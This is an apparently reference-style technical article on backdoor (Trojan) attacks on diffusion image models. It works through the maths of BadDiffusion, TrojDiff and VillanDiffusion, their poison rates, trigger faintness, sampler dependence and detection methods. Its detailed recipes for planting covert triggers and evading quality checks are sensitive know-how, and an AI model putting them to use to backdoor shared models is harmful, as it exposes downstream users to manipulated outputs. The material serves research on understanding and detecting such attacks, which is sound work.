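# Covert backdoors in diffusion models: Trojan noise, learned invisible triggers and the attempts to detect them

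## How diffusion models work and what it means to backdoor one

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into an image by applying a neural network many times. Diffusion models also produce sound, text and molecules, but most research on backdooring them concerns images. A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a diffusion model, the trigger can be part of the starting noise. The backdoored model produces ordinary images unless the noise contains the trigger, in which case it produces the target, an image or class of images that the attacker chose in advance.

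### Training and sampling

The standard formulation, known by the initials DDPM, comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It has a forward process, which destroys an image by mixing in noise over T steps, and a reverse process, which rebuilds an image from noise. Only the reverse process involves learning. Let x_0 be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let ε be noise of the same size from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I), in which every value is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy image at step t is then

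x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here each step s adds a little fresh noise of variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 to α_t, where α_s = 1 − β_s. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. That schedule gives √ᾱ_T ≈ 0.006 (calculated for this reference), so less than one per cent of the image's amplitude survives to the last step, and x_T is pure noise for practical purposes.

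Because the formula jumps straight to any step, training is simple. The training program picks an image, a random step t and some random noise ε, and computes x_t. The network, written ε_θ, receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, since anyone who has x_t and ε can solve the forward formula for x_0. When the noise is heavy the estimate is poor, which is why generation goes in small steps. The procedure that applies the network step by step is the sampler. The DDPM sampler draws x_T from N(0, I) and then computes, for t = T down to 1,

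x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where z is fresh random noise (zero at the last step) and σ_t sets its strength. Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds some fresh noise.

A thousand runs of the network per image is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost of 50,000 small images at about 20 hours on one graphics card. Their alternative sampler, DDIM, works with the same trained network. The training loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0, and not on how one step relates to the next, so a sampler is free to skip steps. DDIM first uses the noise estimate to predict the clean image, x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ)/√ᾱ_t, and then moves to an earlier step s by mixing the same estimated noise back in:

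x_s = √ᾱ_s x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) ε_θ(x_t, t)

(Song and colleagues write α_t for the ᾱ_t used here.) This produces good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. It also adds no fresh noise during sampling, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

Everything so far describes an unconditional model, whose only outside input is noise. A conditional model also takes a text prompt or an image. In the latent diffusion models behind many text-to-image systems, an encoder turns the prompt into vectors that steer the network at every step, and the diffusion runs on a compressed representation instead of on pixels (see the survey *Responsible Diffusion*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Conditional models give an attacker more places to hide a trigger, and some attacks tamper only with the text encoder. With an unconditional model, the attacker can put the trigger only in the starting noise or,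 if the model repairs damaged pictures, in the damaged picture.

### Why altering the data is not enough

Researchers had already studied backdoors in image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carried a certain sticker, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one per cent. They did this mainly by poisoning the training set, adding images that carried the trigger and labelling them with the class they wanted. Ordinary training on the poisoned data then creates the backdoor, because a classifier learns whatever link between input and label the data contain. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters.

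Chen, Song and Li (2023) point out in *TrojDiff* that a diffusion model's training loss never explicitly pairs an input with an output. The network only learns to estimate the noise in partly noised images. If an attacker adds photographs of a cat to a collection of faces, the model will learn to generate a cat occasionally, but from any noise, with no link to a trigger. According to *Elijah*, a paper on detecting such backdoors (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), to create that link the attacker must define a second forward process that leads from the target to noise carrying the trigger. The attacker then trains the network on samples from both this process and the normal one. Chen and colleagues, whose attack uses its own sampler for triggered inputs, call input from N(0, I) "clean noise" and input with the trigger "Trojan noise".

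The contrast with classifiers is weaker for text-to-image models, whose captions work somewhat like labels. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) includes an attack that mislabels some training images with the target text prompt without changing the diffusion process.

### BadDiffusion, a plain example

One of the first attacks of this kind is BadDiffusion, by Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. In their best-known demonstration the model generates faces, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses drawn on the starting noise, and the target is a picture of a cat. Writing y for the target and r for a training picture with the trigger pasted on it, their route is

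x′_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

At step 0 this is the target, and at step T it is the trigger r plus standard Gaussian noise. In between, the target fades out as the trigger fades in. The noise term is the same as in the ordinary forward process, and only the mean of the distribution has moved. The trigger causes this displacement, called the distribution shift, and the model carries it through the sampling steps.

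For clean training examples the loss stays as it was. For poisoned examples the correct answer is no longer ε but ε + c_t r, with

c_t = (1 − √α_t) √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

The fraction simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t). With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, it is about 0.5 at the noisiest step and about 0.005 at the cleanest (again calculated for this reference). So when the trigger is present, the network's noise estimate includes a fraction of the trigger image, which the sampler subtracts along with the real noise. Over a thousand steps, the target gradually replaces the trigger. The user can run the ordinary DDPM sampler, and only the starting noise differs.

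Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, observe that a clean model given noise stamped with the same trigger tends to produce a malformed picture, unlike anything in its training data and far from the target. Backdoor training extends the range of images the model can generate to include the target.

### Publishing the model, and checking it

Training a large model is expensive, so many developers start from one that somebody else has released. Chou and colleagues consider an attacker who exploits this by publishing a backdoored model with a description of its training data. A user downloads the model, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the results match the description. The attacker fully controls the training and may start from a clean public model, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in their survey *Attacks and Defenses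 for Generative Diffusion Models*, note that open platforms such as Hugging Face make manipulated models easy to spread. Truong and Le add company insiders and outside fine-tuning services as possible attackers.

An and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells access to it. An attacker uses the trigger to generate an illegal image, and the company is held responsible. But the attacker must first get triggered noise into the company's system, and a service that accepts only text prompts and draws its own noise offers no obvious way to do that.

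Three measures recur in this literature. The user's check is usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features extracted by a standard image-recognition network; a lower score is better. The attacker's check is the mean squared error (MSE) between the target and the images that triggered noise produces, where a value near zero means a near-perfect copy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target, but definitions of success vary. An and colleagues count an image if its MSE falls below a set threshold, while Chen and colleagues, whose target may be a whole class such as horses, use a classifier to identify successes.

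Figures from different papers therefore do not compare well, and FID is no exception. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, Chen and colleagues report an FID of 3.18 for an unaltered DDPM, computed from 50,000 generated images. Chou and colleagues report 14.83, from 10,000. What matters is the change within one paper. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, with a picture of a hat as the target, the results run as follows:

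| Poison rate | FID, grey-box trigger | MSE, grey-box trigger | FID, stop-sign trigger | MSE, stop-sign trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 7.57 | 0.0043 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 8.17 | 0.00049 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but this seems generous given their own results. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, the MSE at 5% is between 0.05 and 0.17, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 for the original model. An average that high suggests that the model reaches the target on some inputs and misses it on many others. At 10% the MSE is below 0.01 in every combination, and at 20% the copies are nearly exact. The face model needed a higher poison rate. Its MSE for the cat target was still 0.0033 at 20%, and 0.00026 at 30%.

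The FID columns are more worrying for a user because, at these poison rates, the backdoored models score better than the clean model they started from. Somebody choosing between the two by FID would pick the backdoored one. FID gets noticeably worse only at extreme rates, as with one grey-box model that reached an FID of 55 when 90% of the data was poisoned.

### Four senses of "covert"

An attack can escape notice in four separate ways, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

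In the plainest sense, a backdoor is covert if a person looking at the input sees nothing odd. BadDiffusion uses visible triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. An invisible trigger changes each input value by less than a small bound. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for learning such triggers for both unconditional and conditional models.

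A statistical test may detect a trigger that the eye can't see. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values, and a shift too faint to see in any one of them can add up over all of them. The defender also has the advantage of knowing the exact distribution of clean noise, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of normal photographs. Truong and Le try to keep triggered noise close to Gaussian by limiting both how many values the trigger changes and how much it changes each one.

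An attack also has to preserve the model's ordinary outputs, because those are what the downloading user examines. Early attacks did this well. Chen and colleagues compared their backdoored DDPMs with a model that had received the same extra training without the attack, and the average FID on CIFAR-10 rose by at most 0.20, from a baseline of 4.60.

Finally, a user who has downloaded a model can inspect the model itself, searching its parameters for a trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. An and colleagues did this with 151 clean models and 296 backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, which generalises BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model. They told the two groups apart with close to 100% accuracy, even though the backdoors were nearly invisible in the pictures the models ordinarily produced.

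## How TrojDiff builds Trojan noise and trains on it

TrojDiff, the attack by Chen and colleagues, adds a second forward process that ends in triggered noise, as BadDiffusion does. The two attacks differ in how the trigger enters the noise and in what the network learns to predict. BadDiffusion makes a model reproduce one fixed picture, while TrojDiff can also make it generate new pictures from a class that the attacker picks.

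### Blending the trigger into the noise

Let δ be the trigger, an image with values between −1 and 1, and let ε be clean noise. Trojan noise is a weighted average of the two:

x = (1 − γ) δ + γ ε

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of noise in the mixture. Because δ is fixed and ε is Gaussian, the mixture has the Gaussian distribution N(μ, γ²I), with μ = (1 − γ)δ. In their main experiments with this kind of trigger, Chen and colleagues use a picture of Hello Kitty and set γ to 0.6, so the input is 40% picture and 60% noise.

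TrojDiff blends the trigger with the noise, whereas BadDiffusion uses the simpler method of adding it. Chen and colleagues object that the values inside a diffusion model lie roughly between −1 and 1, and that an added trigger would change this range. Ho and colleagues had scaled images to that range so that the network receives consistently scaled inputs throughout the process. The range is loose, since about a third of clean noise values fall outside it. But a calculation for this reference shows that, at a trigger pixel with δ = 1, blending doesn't change how often values exceed 1. Clean noise exceeds 1 in about 16% of draws, and adding the whole trigger raises this to 50%. With blending it stays at 16% for any γ, because (1 − γ) + γε exceeds 1 only when ε does.

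A drawback of blending is that it reduces the variance of the noise. At γ = 0.6, each value has a variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for clean noise. Trojan noise therefore differs from N(0, I) in both mean and variance, whereas BadDiffusion's triggered noise differs only in mean. BadDiffusion also shows that a backdoor can work without blending. Chen and colleagues justify blending with the argument about range, but they do not test the alternative.

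### The path from the target to Trojan noise

The ordinary forward process mixes an image x_0 with clean noise ε. TrojDiff's version starts from a target image, written x̂_0 here, and puts Trojan noise in the place of ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) (μ + γε)

At the last step ᾱ_t is almost zero, so only μ + γε remains, which is the Trojan noise.

This formula jumps from the target straight to step t. The reverse process undoes one step at a time, so Chen and colleagues also need a rule for a single step:

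x_t = √α_t x_{t−1} + k_t μ + √(1 − α_t) γ ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh noise. Each step fades the previous image slightly, then adds a small amount k_t of the trigger and some weakened noise. Truong and colleagues call the second term the "trigger shift" and the third the "noise shift".

The doses must add up to the amount of trigger in the jump formula. Each dose also fades during all the steps that follow it, so by step t only √(α_t ⋯ α_2) k_1 is left of the first one. This gives the condition

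k_t + √α_t k_{t−1} + √(α_t α_{t−1}) k_{t−2} + … + √(α_t ⋯ α_2) k_1 = √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Chen and colleagues write that they could not obtain an analytic solution, and they compute the values numerically from k_1 upwards. In fact a solution follows at once. Apart from k_t itself, the left-hand side is √α_t multiplied by the left-hand side of the same condition for step t − 1, and that condition sets it equal to √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}). Hence

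k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √α_t √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})

with ᾱ_0 = 1. The numerical method produces the same values, so the attack is unchanged, but the closed form makes it easier to see what the doses do. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, k_t is 0.01 at the first step, drops to about 0.003 and climbs back to 0.01 by the last (calculated for this reference). Near the end the trigger has reached its full strength. Each step then fades it by about 1%, and the new dose makes up the loss.

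Training uses only the jump formula and never needs k_t. The attacker needs it later, to run a modified DDPM sampler on triggered inputs.

### One pixel from start to finish

The table follows one pixel through the forward process, using the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The pixel is black in the target (−1) and white in the trigger (δ = 1), and γ = 0.6, so μ is 0.4. All values were calculated for this reference and rounded.

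| Step | Contribution of the target | Contribution of the trigger | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.95 | 0.13 | −0.82 | 0.19 |
| 250 | −0.72 | 0.28 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| 500 | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 750 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

By step 250, the trigger has already reached 69% of its final strength, while the target still dominates the pixel. In BadDiffusion, where the trigger's weight is 1 − √ᾱ_t, it would have reached only 28% by then. TrojDiff's network therefore trains on many images in which the target and the trigger are both clearly present.

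### The training loss

The training program combines ordinary examples with Trojan examples. Each example has its own random step t and its own random noise ε, and the loss has one term for each kind:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖² + E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t)(μ + γε), t)‖²

The first term is the ordinary DDPM loss. In the second, the input contains Trojan noise, but the training target is still ε, unscaled and without the trigger. In BadDiffusion, the target includes a fraction of the trigger.

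Suppose that at step 500 the random draw for the pixel in the table is ε = 0.5. The pixel's value is then 0.39, and the network should predict 0.5. In an ordinary training example with the same underlying black pixel, a value of 0.39 would mean that the noise was 0.7, so the network should predict 0.7. The network cannot tell the two cases apart from this pixel alone, so it has to recognise the trigger from the pattern across the image.

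The network learns to link the trigger to the target because the link makes the noise easier to estimate, although no term in the loss directly rewards it for producing the target when the trigger is present. Trigger and target always occur together in the Trojan examples, so detecting the trigger gives the network information about the image under the noise. If the target is one fixed image, the network can in principle calculate ε exactly by subtracting the known image and trigger from its input. If the target is a class, the trigger narrows down the possible images. At sampling time, the network detects the trigger in the starting noise, and its estimates lead the sampler towards the target.

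Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, interpret TrojDiff this way and describe its trigger as a learned cue. They ran no backdoor attack, but their experiments on other structured noise support part of the idea. They trained small diffusion models with noise from flawed random-number generators, adjusted so that the individual values followed a normal distribution and only their order contained a pattern. In one test they also replaced the training images with fresh random values, so only the noise had structure to learn. With truly independent noise, the lowest possible loss in that test is about 0.184. Models trained on patterned noise could get below 0.184 when tested on noise from the same generator, but did worse than 0.184 on independent noise. Shuffling the values removed most of the advantage. Models trained on independent noise gained nothing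 from patterned noise introduced only at test time.

So a diffusion network can learn a pattern in its noise and come to depend on it, even when each value looks normal alone. Deng and colleagues also found that their models produced better images when the starting noise came from the generator used in training. This effect is weaker than a backdoor, because nobody chose a target and the sampler was an ordinary DDIM. The evidence comes from small models and small images.

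### Two triggers and three kinds of target

The Hello Kitty picture is a blended trigger, which spreads over the whole input. Chen and colleagues also test a patch trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. The same formula covers both if γ can vary from pixel to pixel. For the patch, δ is an all-white image. γ is 1 outside the square, which leaves clean noise there, and 0.1 inside it, which gives values close to 0.9 with a little noise.

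Either trigger can lead to any of three kinds of target:

- **A class the model already knows.** On CIFAR-10 the target class is horses. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that Chen and colleagues use at 64 × 64 pixels, it is smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths.
- **A class the model does not know.** The triggered model draws the handwritten digit 8, which occurs in neither collection.
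- **One fixed image.** The triggered model reproduces a picture of Mickey Mouse.

The first kind needs no new data. The training program uses the horse pictures twice, once with clean noise and once with Trojan noise. The attacker changes only the noise, so someone auditing the training pictures would find nothing wrong, although Chen and colleagues introduce their attack as a danger of manipulated training data. For the other two kinds, the attacker has to supply the digits or the picture of Mickey Mouse.

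### How often the trigger works

Chen and colleagues did not train their models from scratch. They took existing CIFAR-10 and CelebA models and trained them for another 100,000 steps with the combined loss. They then generated 10,000 images from Trojan noise to measure the attack and 50,000 from clean noise to measure ordinary quality. With the DDPM samplers the results were:

| Target | Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack result | CIFAR-10: FID | CelebA: attack result | CelebA: FID |
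|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | Blended | ASR 90.1% | 4.74 | ASR 96.9% | 5.44 |
| Known class | Patch | ASR 79.3% | 4.70 | ASR 92.4% | 5.86 |
| Unknown class | Blended | ASR 99.3% | 4.78 | ASR 99.2% | 5.67 |
| Unknown class | Patch | ASR 99.8% | 4.81 | ASR 99.7% | 5.43 |
| Fixed image | Blended | MSE 0.000010 | 4.59 | MSE 0.0000099 | 5.62 |
| Fixed image | Patch | MSE 0.000015 | 4.63 | MSE 0.00027 | 5.98 |
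| None, extra training only | – | – | 4.60 | – | 5.88 |
| None, original model | – | – | 3.18 | – | 5.89 |

The ASR depends partly on the classifier that decides which images count as successes. The CIFAR-10 classifier recognised 90.0% of real horses from the test set, so an ASR of 90.1% is as high as anyone could expect, and the backdoor may be working nearly every time. The patch trigger is clearly weaker for this target, with an ASR of 79.3%.

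On CelebA, the classifier recognised 89.6% of real faces from the target class and 96.9% of those generated with the trigger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generated faces resemble the training data even more closely than real test images do. The rate could also be higher because the triggered model produces mostly typical faces, which are easy to classify, and few unusual ones. Chen and colleagues measured variety only for images generated from clean noise, so their results can't show whether this happened.

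A second measure, attack precision, is the share of generated images that fall among real target images when a standard network compares their features. It shows that many of the generated handwritten digits did not look quite like real ones, which the ASR does not measure. With the faster DDIM sampler, adapted for the trigger, the classifier still identified about 98% of the CIFAR-10 model's digits as eights, but the attack precision averaged only 65%, compared with 77% for real test digits.

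The same trained network works with both samplers because the training loss is the same for each. With DDIM, the ASR for horses was 87.3% with the blended trigger and 81.5% with the patch, and the MSE for Mickey Mouse stayed below 0.00006 on CIFAR-10. The ASR of the blended horse attack stayed between 85% and 88% as the number of sampling steps varied from 10 to 1,000.

An outside replication in *BackdoorDM* had worse results, with an MSE of 0.07 for TrojDiff on CIFAR-10, thousands of times the figure in the original experiments. *BackdoorDM* used Hello Kitty as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. The original target was different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large needs another explanation.

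*BackdoorDM* also varied the poison rate from 10% to 90%. Over that range, TrojDiff's MSE stayed at 0.07 and its FID between 19.3 and 19.8, while BadDiffusion's MSE fell from 0.02 to below 0.00001. *BackdoorDM* suggests this is because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the data set without altering the existing ones, whereas BadDiffusion changes existing ones. This could explain why ordinary image quality held steady, but not why the copies of the target failed to improve when the model had many more Trojan examples to learn from. The constant error looks more like a systematic mismatch, for instance in how the program scaled the target, than a limit of the attack. TrojDiff also took about 23 hours to run in the benchmark, compared with just over one for BadDiffusion.

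### What the FID comparison hides

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack barely affects ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the six backdoored models have FIDs between 4.59 and 4.81, compared with 4.60 for the baseline, which received the extra training without the backdoor. This is the right comparison for isolating the backdoor's effect.

The original model, however, has an FID of 3.18, so the backdoored models are 44% to 51% worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra training. When they trained a model from scratch with the same public code, it reached an FID of only 5.23, and any good model they trained further with this code drifted towards that level. An attacker who modifies a published model this way still has to accept the loss in quality, whatever its cause.

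Whether a user would notice depends on how the attacker describes the model. In the scenario of Chou and colleagues, the user measures the quality of a downloaded model and compares it with the published description. If the attacker passes the file off as the well-known original, an FID of 4.7 should raise suspicion, because the user expects about 3.2. If the attacker presents it as a new model and states its true FID, the user's measurement will match the description. A poor FID would also not point to a backdoor, since harmless extra training worsened it nearly as much.

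The problem does not arise on CelebA, where the extra training barely changed the FID (5.88 compared with 5.89) and five of the six backdoored models scored better than both. It is also small on CIFAR-10 with the DDIM sampler, where the extra training raised the FID only from 4.21 to 4.25. The effect of the backdoor itself is easier to see there, as the model that draws eights in response to the blended trigger scored 4.98, 0.73 above the baseline. But on CelebA with DDIM, the changes ranged from 0.58 worse to 0.89 better. An attack has no obvious way to improve ordinary images by that much, so at least some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

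Chen and colleagues tested only one of the four senses of "covert", ordinary image quality. They did not try to hide the trigger or test whether a person would notice it, and anyone who looks at the input can see a cartoon at 40% strength or a white square. They also did not apply a statistical test to the noise, which *DisDet* (2024) took up later, or search the trained network for its trigger, as *TERD* (2024) does.

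### How faint the trigger can be

Three further experiments show how much freedom the attacker has. One varied the length of training. In the blended horse attack, the ASR was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000. It levelled off at around 100,000 steps, one eighth of the number Ho and colleagues used to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch. Ordinary image quality stayed stable throughout, so it did not indicate when the backdoor had formed.

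Horses make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a model that ignored the trigger and generated ordinary pictures should score around 10%. The half-trained model scored 0%, so it was probably not producing normal pictures from Trojan noise. That would agree with Truong and Le's observation that a clean model produces malformed images from triggered noise.

The next experiment varied γ for the blended trigger, and the ASR peaked at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.9, where the trigger makes up only a tenth of the input, the ASR fell to 83.4% with the DDPM sampler and 79.1% with DDIM. Chen and colleagues explain that fainter Trojan noise overlaps more with clean noise, so the model has more trouble telling them apart during training. As a result, it sometimes draws something other than a horse.

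The two distributions of starting noise barely overlap even at γ = 0.9, because each input has 3,072 values and the reduced variance alone is enough to separate them (calculated for this reference). The difficulty must lie in what the network learns, perhaps at the early steps, where the picture covers most of the trigger.

A fainter trigger is stealthier but less effective, though the loss is small. Cutting the trigger from 40% of the input to 10% lowered ASR by about seven percentage points with DDPM and eight with DDIM. With a stronger trigger, at γ = 0.3, traces of Hello Kitty remained in the generated pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of randomness in the input. Deng and colleagues add that these results do not show the model learning the trigger instead of the target data. Very small patch triggers were also less effective. A patch of size 1 worked much less well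 than larger ones, while making the patch bigger did little harm.

The last experiment removed the noise from the patch completely, by setting γ to 0 inside the square. The patch then becomes pure white, which seems the more natural choice, but the outputs suffered:

| Target (DDPM sampler) | Measure | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, γ = 0 | CelebA, γ = 0.1 | CelebA, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
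| Known class | Attack precision | 72.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| Unknown class | Attack precision | 75.3% | 40.1% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Fixed image | MSE | 0.000015 | 0.0024 | 0.00027 | 0.0022 |

A grey square always appeared in the corner of the generated digits. According to Chen and colleagues, the model cannot turn fixed pixels into varied outputs, so every input pixel needs some randomness, and 10% is enough.

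A more exact explanation, worked out for this reference, follows from TrojDiff's formulas. To predict the clean image, the attacker's sampler subtracts the trigger and then the network's noise estimate multiplied by γ. Where γ is 0, the network therefore has no control over the pixels. The sampler removes the white trigger there and nothing replaces it, so the prediction is very close to 0, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white).

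The size of the error also fits. A grey square in an otherwise perfect copy would give an MSE of 0.0022, close to both measured values in the table. This assumes that the patch is 3 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CelebA, that the corner of the Mickey Mouse picture is pure black or pure white, and that the MSE uses pixel values from 0 to 1. With DDIM, the CelebA figure is about the same, but the CIFAR-10 figure is higher, at 0.0035. Horses were affected much less, probably because a small grey corner is less out of place in a photograph than in a white digit on a black background.

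## Who controls the sampler, and why it matters

When the input contains a trigger, the sampling steps have to remove it along with the noise. TrojDiff removes the trigger with a modified sampler, while BadDiffusion and its successor VillanDiffusion train the network so that an ordinary sampler removes it. This difference affects who can activate the backdoor.

### Two ways to remove the trigger

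In both kinds of attack, each forward step adds a small dose of the trigger. In TrojDiff the dose is k_t μ. In BadDiffusion it is (1 − √α_t) r, and the whole step is

x_t = √α_t x_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) r + √(1 − α_t) ε_t

The reverse step must take the dose out again. TrojDiff's network estimates only ε, so the sampler has to subtract the trigger itself. The formula that Chen and colleagues use for this simplifies (for this reference) to

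x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − k_t μ − γ(1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) + γσ_t z

Unlike ordinary DDPM, this Trojan sampler subtracts k_t μ and multiplies both the noise estimate and the fresh noise by γ. The DDIM version replaces every ε_θ in the ordinary formula with μ + γε_θ. Both sampling programs must contain the trigger and the value of γ.

For BadDiffusion, the step that undoes the forward process is

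x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − √α_t) r − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) + σ_t z

The ordinary sampler has no term for r, but it multiplies the network's output by (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) and subtracts the result. If the network outputs ε + c_t r, where c_t is 1 − √α_t divided by that factor, the subtraction removes exactly the right amount of r, so Chou and colleagues train the network on that shifted target. The bi-level attack on invisible triggers also uses a shifted target.

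### TrojDiff's network in an ordinary sampler

According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker supplies only the trained parameters, and the user, unaware of the trigger, generates images with the ordinary sampler. But that sampler lacks the correction TrojDiff relies on. As An and colleagues write, TrojDiff "needs to manually switch to a separate backdoor reverse process". Chen and colleagues ran Trojan noise only through their own samplers, so their results do not show what an ordinary one would do with it.

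The formulas suggest that an ordinary DDPM sampler would fail to remove the trigger added at each step, subtract 1/γ times as much estimated noise as it should, and add fresh noise at full strength. The table shows the effect by step 900, a tenth of the way through sampling, for the blended trigger with γ = 0.6. The calculation, made for this reference, assumes that the network treats everything except the target and a trigger of normal strength as noise.

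| Sampler | Strength of the trigger | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan sampler | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary DDPM | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary DDIM | about 0.7 | about 0.3 |

With DDPM, the error stays moderate because the network's noise estimate includes the surplus trigger, so the sampler subtracts part of that surplus. The trigger levels off at 0.57. DDIM adds no fresh noise to replace what it wrongly subtracts, so its input drifts towards the trigger image alone.

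Under the same assumption, the sampler would still reach a fixed target image in both cases, since the trigger and the noise fade together as sampling ends. But a real network has been trained only on mixtures like the one in the first row and may fail on the others. TrojDiff's backdoor might therefore still work with an ordinary DDPM sampler and is less likely to work with DDIM, though only an experiment could show whether this is right.

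### Why BadDiffusion fails with fast samplers

BadDiffusion works with the ordinary DDPM sampler, but many users prefer faster ones. Most of these are deterministic, meaning they add no fresh noise after the start. A DDPM step subtracts about twice as much estimated noise as a deterministic step of the same length, because it then adds some noise back. The fraction c_t is set for the larger subtraction, so a deterministic sampler removes only about half as much of the trigger as it should at each step. To remove the full amount, it would need a network that outputs ε + 2c_t r.

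Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, derived this factor of two and built a more general attack around it. They describe the forward process as

x′_t = α̂(t) y + ρ̂(t) r + β̂(t) ε

where the three functions set how much of the target, the trigger and the noise is present at each step. The network's training target contains a number ζ, which is 1 for samplers that add fresh noise and 0 for deterministic ones. With the DDPM noise schedule, the target works out as ε + (2/(1 + ζ)) c_t r (simplified for this reference). Setting ζ = 1 gives BadDiffusion.

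They tested the theory using η, the DDIM setting that controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds. At η = 0 it adds none, and at η = 1 it adds as much as DDPM. The table compares BadDiffusion with VillanDiffusion trained for deterministic samplers, on CIFAR-10 with the stop-sign trigger, the hat target and a 20% poison rate.

| η | BadDiffusion: MSE | VillanDiffusion: MSE | BadDiffusion: FID | VillanDiffusion: FID |
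|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.000039 | 10.83 | 10.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.0000035 | 10.47 | 9.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.0026 | 13.61 | 10.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 | 19.96 | 12.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 | 25.18 | 13.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.146 | 26.62 | 18.16 |

An unaltered model has an MSE of about 0.24 here, so BadDiffusion fails completely at every η below 1. (One passage in the paper's main text reverses this result, but the detailed figures agree with the theory.) Even at a poison rate of 50%, BadDiffusion's MSE is still 0.235 at η = 0. It was almost the same with three other deterministic samplers, UniPC, DPM-Solver and PNDM, while VillanDiffusion's MSE with them was 0.0001 or less.

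VillanDiffusion tolerates a little fresh noise but fails when there is a lot. An attacker therefore has to guess, before training, which kind of sampler the user will run. Deterministic samplers are probably the better guess because they are fast. A suspicious user could exploit this by switching to a sampler that adds fresh noise, but in this experiment that raised the VillanDiffusion model's FID from 10.5 to 18.2. Switching would also not stop a backdoor trained for such samplers.

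With TrojDiff, by contrast, the attacker needs control of the sampling program but doesn't have to guess its settings. The network predicts plain ε, which works with any amount of fresh noise as long as the sampler contains the correction. When Chen and colleagues varied η from 0 to 1 in their Trojan DDIM sampler, the ASR for horses averaged 87.3% and hardly changed.

### How far VillanDiffusion reaches

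The general formula also covers models with other noise schedules. In DDPM the picture fades as the noise grows, whereas in some score-based models, a related family, the picture keeps its full strength and the noise grows until it hides the picture. Chou and colleagues attacked both kinds, as well as latent diffusion models.

The results are strongest for DDPM on CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues consider a poison rate of about 10% sufficient, but with the stop sign and the hat, the MSE at that rate was between 0.012 and 0.031 for the deterministic samplers. At 20% it was below 0.0002 for all of them, which is much stronger evidence that the attack succeeded. FID was better than the original model's at both rates.

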